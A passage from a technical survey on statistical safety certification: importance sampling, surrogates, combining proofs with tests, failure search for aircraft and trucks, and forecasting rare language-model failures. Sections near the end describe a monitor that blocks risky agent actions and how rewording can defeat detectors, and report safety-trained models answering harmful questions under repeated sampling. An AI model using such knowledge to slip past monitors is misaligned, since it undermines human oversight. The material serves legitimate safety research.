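A tester can also draw a fixed share of the tests from the ordinary input distribution, which is called a defensive mixture. If half the tests are ordinary, no condition appears less than half as often as it does in use, so no weight can exceed 2. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, used this cap to derive a confidence bound. The exact calculation for counts of failures doesn't apply here, because the weighted results are no longer simply 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

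Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. In a simulated test of a car braking behind another, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the usual bound for plain sampling. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N.

However, the last term means that the bound needs many tests when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence with W = 2, the term is about 17/N, even if the tests target failures perfectly. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take at least 172,000 tests with this bound, compared with about 30,000 plain tests without a failure. Importance sampling can produce an accurate estimate from a few hundred tests, but this bound can't give an equally strong guarantee from so few. Requiring more tests is reasonable,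 because a few hundred could all miss a condition that causes failures, such as an icy bridge.

### Surrogate models

When each simulation is slow, a tester can fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of tests nobody has run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty at every point. After each round, the method fits the surrogate to all the results so far and chooses three new tests:

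- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, with more attention at first to common conditions
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, where common conditions are more likely to come up

Combining the three ways of choosing tests helps because each has a different weakness. On a test problem with two separate failure regions, 90 tests chosen with the combination gave an error of 3.6%. Testing only near the boundary gave an error of 94%, because this can miss a whole region. Testing only where the surrogate was uncertain gave an error of 4.4%, so tests of this kind accounted for most of the accuracy on this problem.

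The study then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests because the method concentrated on difficult approaches. After weighting to correct for this, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests.

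That probability comes from the surrogate's predictions at 250,000 grid points, so any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate. The true rate is unknown, but about 17,000 plain tests would measure it to within about 10%. The grid is also practical only for a few inputs, since an equally fine grid for six inputs would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points.

Renganathan and Booth's method corrects for errors in the surrogate. It calculates the surrogate's failure probability from many predictions, which take little computation, then adds a correction based on the weighted differences between the surrogate's predictions and the results of real tests. The same tests also improve the surrogate and the proposal, whereas older methods typically use separate tests for each.

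On a test function with two inputs and a failure probability of 9.1 in 100,000, the estimate settled after about 200 tests, while plain sampling would need about 1.1 million for a 10% error. The initial five tests missed three of the four failure regions, but the method found all four within 45 tests. It draws some tests from the ordinary input distribution to help find these regions, and reduces their share over time.

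These reductions are large, but the test function is smooth, so the result at one point helps predict results at nearby points. The experiments also used only two to five inputs. A street with pedestrians, vehicles and changing light has far more, and a small change, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, can turn a safe scene into a collision.

### The simulator and the input distribution

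An estimate that is accurate for a simulator may still be wrong for the real system. If the simulator doesn't reproduce glare on a wet runway, no sampling method will find the failures that glare causes. Guided testing can make this worse, because it concentrates on unusual conditions, where developers have often had the least chance to check the simulator against reality. For the runway detector, *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests repeating a representative set of the simulated approaches in a real aircraft, except those that are unsafe to fly, and comparing the results.

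A wrong assumption about the input distribution can cause even larger errors. Suppose a system fails when a sensor error exceeds five units, and the tester assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The failure probability is then about 2.9 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the probability is about 27 in 10 million. A 10% mistake about ordinary sensor noise therefore makes the estimate almost ten times too low. Running more simulations with the same assumption would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

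The runway estimate depends on similar assumptions. It assumes that approach angles follow a bell curve centred on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree. The study recommends learning these distributions from flight records instead. The estimate also leaves out weather, time of day and differences between airports.

Testers can at least check how much such assumptions matter, often without running new tests. In the detector example, replacing the ordinary mix of conditions with the night-time taxi service's mix changes only the weights, so testers can estimate the taxi service's failure probability from the same 100,000 tests. This works only if the original tests included enough of the conditions that are common in the new mix.

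## What is gained by combining proof with sampling?

Suppose a verifier proves that a system never fails on inputs that make up 99.9% of its use, and can't settle the other 0.1%. Any failures must lie in that 0.1%, so the developer can run all the tests there. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unsettled inputs. At 95% confidence, the failure probability over all inputs is then below

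0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Testing alone would need about 3 million tests, and all but about 3,000 of them would fall on inputs that the verifier had already settled.

If the proof leaves a share m of the input probability uncovered, n tests drawn from that share without a failure bound the overall failure probability at about 3m/n. For the same bound, a proof that covers 99.9% of the input probability reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of 1,000, while one that covers half reduces it only by a factor of 2.

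### Measuring the unproved share

The 3,000 tests must be drawn at random from the unproved inputs, in proportion to how often each input occurs in use. A tester can get them by drawing ordinary inputs and keeping only those that the proof doesn't cover. This takes about 3 million draws, but for most of them the tester only checks whether the proof applies, which usually takes much less computation than running a simulation.

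The tester also has to know m. If a formula describes the input distribution, the tester may be able to calculate m exactly. Otherwise, the tester can estimate it from recorded inputs, as *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) suggests. If 100 of 100,000 recorded inputs fall outside the proof, the upper 95% bound on m is about 0.118%. The recorded sample and the tests then each have a 5% chance of making the combined claim wrong, which adds up to almost 10%. Allowing 2.5% for each brings the total back to 5%, but raises the bound on the failure rate from 1 in a million to about 1.5 in a million.

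Walker and Lomuscio also calculated how much a proof adds to a standard statistical bound. In their example, a classifier gets 5% of 100 test inputs wrong. A proof that it makes no errors on a set of inputs with 21% of the total probability cuts the chance that the bound is wrong from 5% to 2.5%. About 23 more tests would have reduced it by the same amount.

They ran no experiments, and they point out that the benefit depends on verifying regions with substantial probability. This is a serious obstacle for images, because a certificate for a photograph typically covers changes of a few brightness steps, and a new photograph almost never falls that close to an old one. Even thousands of certificates may cover almost none of the probability. The approach suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, and conditions that engineers can describe in a few numbers, such as the width of the car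 ahead.

### Enclosing the regions that may fail

Importance sampling can miss a whole kind of failure, such as failures on icy bridges. To avoid this, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed in *Robustness of Neural Networks* first using proof to find a region that contains every possible failure, then sampling inside it.

They wanted to check a new property, which they called probabilistic robustness. Requiring the same output for any two inputs within a distance δ of each other is so strict that most real networks would violate it. Probabilistic robustness allows a small share of violations:

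P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x and x′ are two random inputs from the input distribution, and f gives the network's output. With k = 2, inputs 0.01 apart must give outputs at most 0.02 apart. With ε = 0.001, at most 1 in 1,000 close pairs may break this rule.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes one input to the joint network.
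2. Start from the outputs that break the rule and work backwards using abstract interpretation, which replaces a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it. This gives a list of flat-sided regions that together contain every failing pair, and usually many harmless pairs as well.
3. Sample pairs inside each region, discard those more than δ apart, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a failing pair.
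4. Add up the estimates and accept the network if the total is at most ε.

Because every failing pair lies inside one of the regions, sampling each region separately ensures that none is overlooked. But the last step compares ε with an estimate rather than a confidence bound. If the true probability were 0.11% and the estimate were 0.09%, the algorithm would accept a network that exceeds the 0.1% limit. Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments because they were still writing the software. The definition is also awkward for images, since two photographs picked at random are almost never nearly identical.

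Proof can sometimes eliminate sampling error altogether. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a method that splits the input space into boxes and uses bound propagation to prove that the network is safe throughout a box or fails throughout it. If the safe boxes hold 99.2% of the probability, the failing boxes 0.3% and the undecided boxes 0.5%, the failure probability must be between 0.3% and 0.8%. The method keeps splitting the most probable undecided boxes to narrow this range. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

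The method requires an input distribution for which a computer can calculate the probability of any box, and it ignores rounding errors. When splitting becomes too slow, a tester could sample inputs from the undecided boxes instead. In the example, if 300 such tests produced no failures, the upper limit would fall from 0.8% to about 0.305%, at 95% confidence.

Sampling can also help a verifier choose where to split the input space. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, divides the space accordingly, and then computes a guaranteed range for the probability of safety. The range is valid whichever samples are drawn, though unlucky samples can make it wider or slower to compute.

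### Guarantees from a limited number of samples

The confidence bound for importance sampling from Dietrich and colleagues needs no proof about the system. They also tried it on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million tests, the bound on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling, and the true value was about 1.37%. They had used earlier tests to estimate where failures were likely, and the estimated region missed some failures. The bound was still valid because they drew 85% of the tests from the ordinary input distribution.

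If a proof shows that every failure lies in a region with probability m, those ordinary tests become unnecessary. The tester can draw every test from that region, choosing inputs in proportion to how common they are in use. Every failure then has the same weight, m, so the exact calculation for counts of failures applies again. If the proof rules out failures in 99% of the probability, m is 0.01, and showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes 300 tests, rather than the 172,000 or more that the weighted bound needs.

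Some work on "certifying" robustness is purely statistical. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a program that generates realistic inputs of each class. For each input, they estimate how often small random changes make the network fail. They then plot, for each tolerance t, the share of inputs on which at most a fraction t of the changes cause a failure. This curve describes a network far better than results for a few chosen photographs do.

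They guarantee that the estimated share is probably within a chosen margin of the true one. By the standard inequality they cite, a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 generated inputs, while a margin of one in a million would require 1.8 trillion. Running multilevel splitting on every input would also take too long, so they combine it with a faster estimate that assumes the network's scores roughly follow a bell curve. The bell-curve estimate is useful for comparing networks but isn't suited to showing that failures are extremely rare.

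### Contracts between components

A car's braking system contains sensors, software and brakes, and no single method can verify all of them. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets engineers write a contract for each component, stating what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. For example, a laser sensor might guarantee an accurate distance as long as there is no rain or snow. Engineers can support a contract with simulated tests, a proof checked by the program Lean, or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification.

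If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This rule adds the failure probabilities, so it is valid even if the failures are related. If the distance reading is accurate in at least 95.6% of cases and the brakes work in at least 99%, both hold in at least 94.6%. The tool also multiplies the two confidence levels, which assumes that the engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently. This assumption makes little difference when both levels are high. Two levels of 99.9% multiply to just over 99.8%. Without assuming independence, the two 0.1% chances of error add up to at most 0.2%, which leaves a confidence of at least 99.8%.

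Vin and colleagues tested the tool on a car's emergency braking and on a drone flying along a wall. The car uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median must be accurate, whatever the camera reads. The manufacturers' guarantees for those two sensors covered 35% of the simulated conditions, so they could run all the tests on the other 65%. The table shows the lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour after eight hours of simulation.

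| | Conditions covered without tests | Bound when testing all conditions | Bound when testing only the rest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the drone, the upper limit on the failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, which is about what the formula 3m/n gives when 47% of the conditions remain to be tested.

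For braking, the combined method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than ordinary testing did in eight hours, but skipping 35% of the tests can't make testing 32 times faster. The assumed sensor guarantees probably also excluded some failures that ordinary testing had counted. If so, much of the gain depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being correct. The braking bound also can't rise above 99%, however long the tests run, because the researchers assumed that the brakes work at least 99% of the time.

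Skipping tests saves time only if the tool can tell from the starting scene, such as the weather, that the proved contract applies. Writing the braking proofs by hand also took the researchers significant time, whereas Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs. All these probabilities describe the simulated systems, and the researchers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

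### Tool errors that may coincide

Software agents often rely on tools that sometimes make mistakes, such as a program that removes personal data from a file. Suppose data leaks only if two such tools both miss it, and their error rates are 1% and 2%. If the errors are independent, both tools miss it 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of the time. But both tools may miss the same things, such as phone numbers written out in words. If the second tool misses everything the first one misses, both fail 1% of the time, or 50 times as often. They can't fail together more often than that, because the first tool fails only 1% of the time.

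*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. Before the agent carries out each action, a monitor calculates the highest probability of a policy violation consistent with the known error rates, and blocks the action if this exceeds a chosen limit. The error rates are upper confidence bounds from tests of each tool, and the rest of the calculation is a proof.

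In the main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, adds file B, and emails the result. A is sensitive with probability 90%, the removal tool fails with probability 10%, and B is sensitive with probability 20%. Sensitive data from A gets through only if A is sensitive and the tool fails, so the probability of this is at most 10%, the smaller of the two. In the worst case, this never happens when B is also sensitive, so the probabilities add up to a total risk of 30%. If the three events are independent, the risk is 27.2%. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would therefore block the email using the worst-case figure but allow it if it assumed independence.

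An exact calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations. The monitor tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, which can overstate the worst-case risk but never understate it. On recorded sequences of agents' shell commands, the monitor took 0.22 seconds on average and, with a risk limit of 20%, blocked the same actions that the exact calculation would have blocked.

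A method that assumed independence caught only 60% of those actions, but it also picked each error rate at random from its possible range. When the researchers used the top of the range instead, it caught 95.8%, so most of the shortfall didn't come from assuming independence. The researchers made up the error rates and left out the more complex sequences. The experiment shows that the fast calculation closely matches the exact one, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

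The worst-case approach becomes less useful as an agent's task gets longer. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case probability that at least one does is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. The monitor would then block the agent from sending anything, unless engineers can justify a narrower assumption about how the files are related.

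### What each guarantee means

Papers on "verification" offer several different kinds of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Example | Information about inputs | Chance that the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | No input in this set causes a failure | The set | None |
| Probability | Between 0.3% and 0.8% of inputs cause a failure | A formula for the input distribution | None |
| Probability with confidence | Fewer than 1 in a million inputs cause a failure, at 95% confidence | Random draws from the input distribution | Up to 5% |

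The last column assumes that the software has no bugs and that the model of the system is correct. If any of the evidence comes from sampling, the result is at best a probability with a confidence level, even if the rest is proved. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for "probabilistic verification", uses sampling throughout, so it also belongs in the bottom row.

A statistical bound can be more useful than a worst-case guarantee. A proof that covers only 10% of a system's inputs leaves open the possibility that the system fails on all the others. A regulator would usually find it more valuable to know that the failure rate over all inputs is at most one in a million, even with a 5% chance that this bound is wrong.

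### When the input distribution shifts

*Science of Safe AI* describes probabilistic guarantees as "brittle in handling distribution shifts". Combining them with proof only partly fixes this. In the opening example, suppose the system moves to a new city and the unproved inputs rise from 0.1% to 1% of use. The proof still holds for every input it covered, but if the mix of unproved inputs stays the same, the bound rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

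If that mix changes too, the 3,000 tests may no longer be representative, because a condition that none of them included could now be common. The developer can then be sure only that the failure probability is at most 1%, which is what it would be if the system failed on every unproved input. This bound is 10,000 times the original, but testing alone would not provide a bound.

The developer can also track the unproved share while the system is in use, by counting how often inputs fall outside the proof. Counting them doesn't require knowing whether the system handled them correctly, so it can give a warning before any failure occurs. If the input distribution changes, a developer using the boxes from Boetius and colleagues' method could apply the new distribution to the same boxes and calculate a new range for the failure probability without repeating the proofs.

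None of this helps if the bound was based on the wrong distribution from the start. Mangal and colleagues expect that the true distribution will usually be unknown, and suggest using a standard one instead. The result may still help compare networks, but it isn't the probability that a network will fail in actual use.

An attacker could choose an input from the unproved 0.1% every time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore have to assume that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. The assumption is reasonable for a tool that processes only trusted files, but much harder to defend for a detector that reads emails from strangers, who can keep rewording a message until the detector misses it.

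## Under what conditions does a system fail?

Developers need to know which conditions make a system fail so they can fix it and decide where to allow its use. They usually look for these conditions in a simulator by varying the disturbances, meaning everything the system doesn't control, such as wind, sensor errors and other drivers.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure and all failures

Let x be the full list of disturbances in one run, and let p(x) be how likely x is when the system is in use. Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail, and most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Failure sampling draws many failing x in proportion to p(x), so each kind of failure is as common among the samples as it would be among failures in use.

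Only failure sampling describes the whole set of failures. Suppose a car fails in one scene with a probability of 1 in a million and in 1,000 foggy scenes with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. Falsification could return any of the 1,001 scenes. Most-likely failure analysis would return the single scene, because it is ten times as likely as any one foggy scene. But the foggy scenes together cause 99% of failures, so fixing only the most likely failure would remove only 1% of failures.

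The most likely failure can also look different from a typical one. Suppose a run contains 200 random sensor errors, each drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and only the last five affect the outcome. In the most likely failing run, the other 195 errors are all exactly zero, which almost never happens in practice.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification often finds failures that no system could avoid, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a way to look for likelier ones. They use reinforcement learning to train a program that controls the disturbances. At each time step it observes the state of the simulation, s, and chooses the next disturbance, x. The total reward for a run is

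Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the system fails, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it doesn't

Here the sum covers every time step t, R is a fixed bonus, and d is how far the run was from a failure, such as the closest distance between two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the likeliest earns the most. Take three runs with three disturbances each, and set R to zero:

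| Probabilities of the disturbances | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Collision | −6.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | Collision | −8.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Miss by 50 metres | −52.1 |

The top run scores highest, but if the bottom run had missed by only 1 metre, it would have scored −3.1, higher than both collisions. The tester therefore has to make the bonus for a failure, or the penalty for a miss, large enough to outweigh differences in likelihood.

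Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The prototypes were compiled programs whose internal state the search couldn't observe, so they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

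The simulated pilots obeyed each initial advisory after five seconds, and the search controlled how they flew when they weren't following an advisory. The search found failures, defined as near mid-air collisions, in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Plain simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres. In about 6 million plain simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 1.7 per 10,000. The search was useful because it showed how failures happen. The researchers sorted them by hand and found several patterns:

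- Two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot who obeyed the advice to climb started from below the other aircraft.
- Three aircraft received conflicting messages from a scheme that coordinates them only in pairs, and all three were then told to climb at the same rate.
- A pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft just before they passed.

The developers already knew about the three-aircraft problem and were working on it. Lee and colleagues thought the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. Which failure counts as most likely depends on the model of disturbances.

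The method can also compare two systems by rewarding runs in which one fails and the other doesn't. Out of 2,700 starting situations, the search found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but it sometimes did worse than TCAS when aircraft were climbing or descending fast, because it alerted later.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

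Adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one kind of failure, because it earns no extra reward for finding another. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a diffusion model instead. This is the kind of model behind many image generators, and it learns to turn random noise into realistic examples in many small steps. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances:

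1. Run the simulator with ordinary disturbances and record each run's margin, meaning how far it was from failure.
2. Train the model on these sequences and their margins, so that it can generate sequences for a requested margin.
3. Request sequences with margins between the current threshold and zero, simulate them, and measure their actual margins.
4. Lower the threshold to a level that a fixed share of the new runs reach, such as half, and retrain the model on the most dangerous runs so far.
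5. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches zero.

Multilevel splitting uses its rising levels in a similar way, but it makes small changes to existing inputs, while the diffusion model generates whole new sequences.

To check whether the method found every kind of failure, the researchers collected 1,000 failures of each system by plain sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, this took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. They then gave each search method 100,000 runs to learn from and counted how many of the 1,000 failures were close to a run it generated.

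| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | Plain-sampling failures with a generated run nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced a failure nine times out of ten but missed almost all the ways in which the lander fails. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that a search has found most of the ways a system can fail. Simpler samplers can also get the proportions of different failures wrong. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of a fairly rare kind and too few of two others.

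As with splitting, this check works only where plain sampling can find enough failures.

### Tests on a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues ran the two guided searches, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, on a commercial truck's planning software. In the scenario, another vehicle cut into the truck's lane, and the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors followed a bell curve that widened with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 metres. A run counted as a failure if the truck hit the vehicle.

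| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | None | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

By the rule of three, the 2,000 plain runs support only the claim that fewer than about 1 run in 670 ends in a collision. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failures, but the collisions it found required far less likely errors than the collisions the diffusion model found. In preliminary trials, changing one setting, the learning rate, cut the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 3%. A search that finds few failures may therefore be badly tuned, so its result is weak evidence that the system is safe.

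Each failure is a long list of position errors, from which an engineer can learn little. The researchers used principal component analysis to find a few patterns that, added together in different amounts, approximate every list. They applied it to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, grouped the results into three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Collisions happened only when the truck perceived the other vehicle as farther left than it was, and the errors just before impact mattered most.

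This summary covers only the failures that one search found, and the truck may fail in other ways. The eigenfailures also include an earlier error to the right, which came from the search itself and wasn't needed for a collision. For errors along the road, the three main patterns explained only 40% of the variation.

Warner and colleagues modeled sensor errors with a bell curve instead of measuring real ones. They treat the curve as the worst that a sensor specification allows, and argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. That is doubtful, because the curve limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. If the simulator draws a new error at each step, the chance of ten leftward errors in a row is about 1 in 1,000. A badly aligned camera could produce such a run on every trip while staying within the size limit.

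### From failures to rules

Some methods produce descriptions in words. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, build decision trees that sort recorded runs using yes-or-no questions about events over time, such as whether "at some point, an advisory is active and the vertical rate is less than 2". The algorithm looks for the question that best separates the runs by outcome, with a penalty for long questions, then repeats this within each group. The answers that lead to a group form its description.

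*World2Rules* (2026) learned 15 rules from 300 reports of runway violations. One rule predicts a collision when an aircraft crosses a runway where another is landing. A Stanford thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, evolves logical formulas that describe which disturbances cause a failure.

A rule is most useful when the tester also reports how many failures the rule covers and how much of the system's use it applies to. The pedestrian detector discussed earlier, which does worst on rainy nights, has an overall failure probability of 1 in 1,750.

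| Rule | Share of driving it applies to | Share of failures it covers | Failure probability in all other driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a rainy night | 2% | 70% | 1 in 5,800 |
| It is a rainy night or dusk | 10% | 84% | 1 in 10,000 |

These shares have to reflect ordinary use. In the importance-sampling example, 94% of the unweighted misses came from rainy nights, but weighting the misses corrects that share to 70%. Adaptive stress testing doesn't provide such weights, so the size of a cluster of its failures doesn't show how common that kind of failure is. The tester should also check the rule on new failures, since a rule usually fits the failures it was learned from better than it fits new ones.

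A developer can turn a rule into a limit on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate. Banning the car from driving on rainy nights would remove 70% of the misses and 2% of the driving. This works only if the car can detect the condition in time. It can detect rain and darkness, but it can't predict that the next pedestrian's coat will match the colour of the wall behind them.

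A rule with a threshold, such as "the car fails when the gap is under 20 metres", holds only if a car that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight openly available autopilots for this property and a related kind of consistency, and most fell short. A developer who finds failures at 15 metres and none at 20 should therefore still test at 30.

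### Do simulated failures match real ones?

In *From Research to Practice*, 21 practitioners at one car company discussed 17 research papers, 16 of them about generating dangerous test scenarios. They considered most of the methods relevant. For example, one paper put a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's clothes, and the practitioners had seen clothing colours hide pedestrians in practice. But they doubted that many generated scenarios were realistic, and they couldn't tell how researchers had checked the quality of their simulators. They also found that methods with many stages were hard to fit into their existing tools, and many of their own scenarios were recorded drives that they couldn't freely alter. In a separate vote, five practitioners rated the importance of checking simulators against reality 4.2 out of 5, the third-highest score among 12 questions.

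Their doubts about realism have some support. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that found other vehicles had caused 151 of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer. A developer who counted all 192 against the car would reject it unfairly. However, a car can sometimes avoid an accident that another driver causes, so whether the car could have avoided the accident is a better test than who caused it. Warner and colleagues applied this test to the nine collisions that the diffusion model found. They concluded that avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and they attributed the other five to the planning software.

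Even a failure the system could have avoided may occur only in the simulator. Warner and colleagues state that they didn't explore the gap between simulation and reality, and Delecki and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. By contrast, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the team behind ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to check and correct its simulators. But the aircraft had to stay safely apart, so the team couldn't use the flights to check how accurately the simulators modeled near-collisions.

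A simulator can also miss failures that happen on the road. To address this, Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, use language models to turn US crash reports into simulated scenarios. They note that a standard test in which the car ahead brakes varies only the vehicles' speeds and ignores conditions such as roadworks. But the language model may change a crash to suit the simulator, so the scenario doesn't always reproduce what happened. Of 2,295 reports, they dropped 384 because the description was redacted and 1,676 because the vehicles' movements were unknown or, like reversing, hard to simulate. That left 235.

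## Can rare failures of language models be forecast?

A tester can send a chatbot the same prompts that users send, but far fewer of them. A test set usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the failure 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests in which none occurred.

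### Elicitation probabilities

A language model may refuse a query 99 times and answer it the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single response to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal in a test, even though one was a near miss with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other had a probability of 1 in a billion.

A model that avoids giving a harmful answer once will often give one if it answers the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without any trick to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of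 them. For the other four models, the share ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with the single most likely answer, and from 17.9% to 99.5% with 10,000 answers.

### Extending a straight line

Suppose a developer has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 test queries. The cutoff for the top 0.1% of queries roughly indicates how high the probability will be for the worst query in 1,000. To forecast the worst query in 100,000, the developer needs the cutoff for the top 0.001%, but 1,000 queries are too few to show it.

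Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score is −3.0 for a probability of one in a billion, −1.9 for 1 in 1,000, −0.8 for 1 in 10 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. It has no upper limit, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability below 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for the highest scores

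log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. It fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.

For example, if ψ is −2.0 for the top 1% of queries and −1.6 for the top 0.1%, then a is about −5.76, b is about −16.1, and every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.4 to the score.

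| Share of queries | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −2.0 (measured) | 0.06% |
| Top 0.1% | −1.6 (measured) | 0.7% |
| Top 0.01% | −1.2 (forecast) | 3.6% |
| Top 0.001% | −0.8 (forecast) | 11% |

With the printed sign, the same numbers would give over 99% in the bottom row.

Small errors in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the second measured probability were 0.4% instead of 0.7%, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 5%, and if it were 1.1%, the forecast would be 19%. With only ten points to fit, errors of this size are likely, and the method doesn't produce a margin of error.

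The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three curves, and a straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel because a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way with more training, and they suggest that drawing more queries in search of the worst one is similar. This analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on whether its forecasts are right.

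### How accurate were the forecasts?

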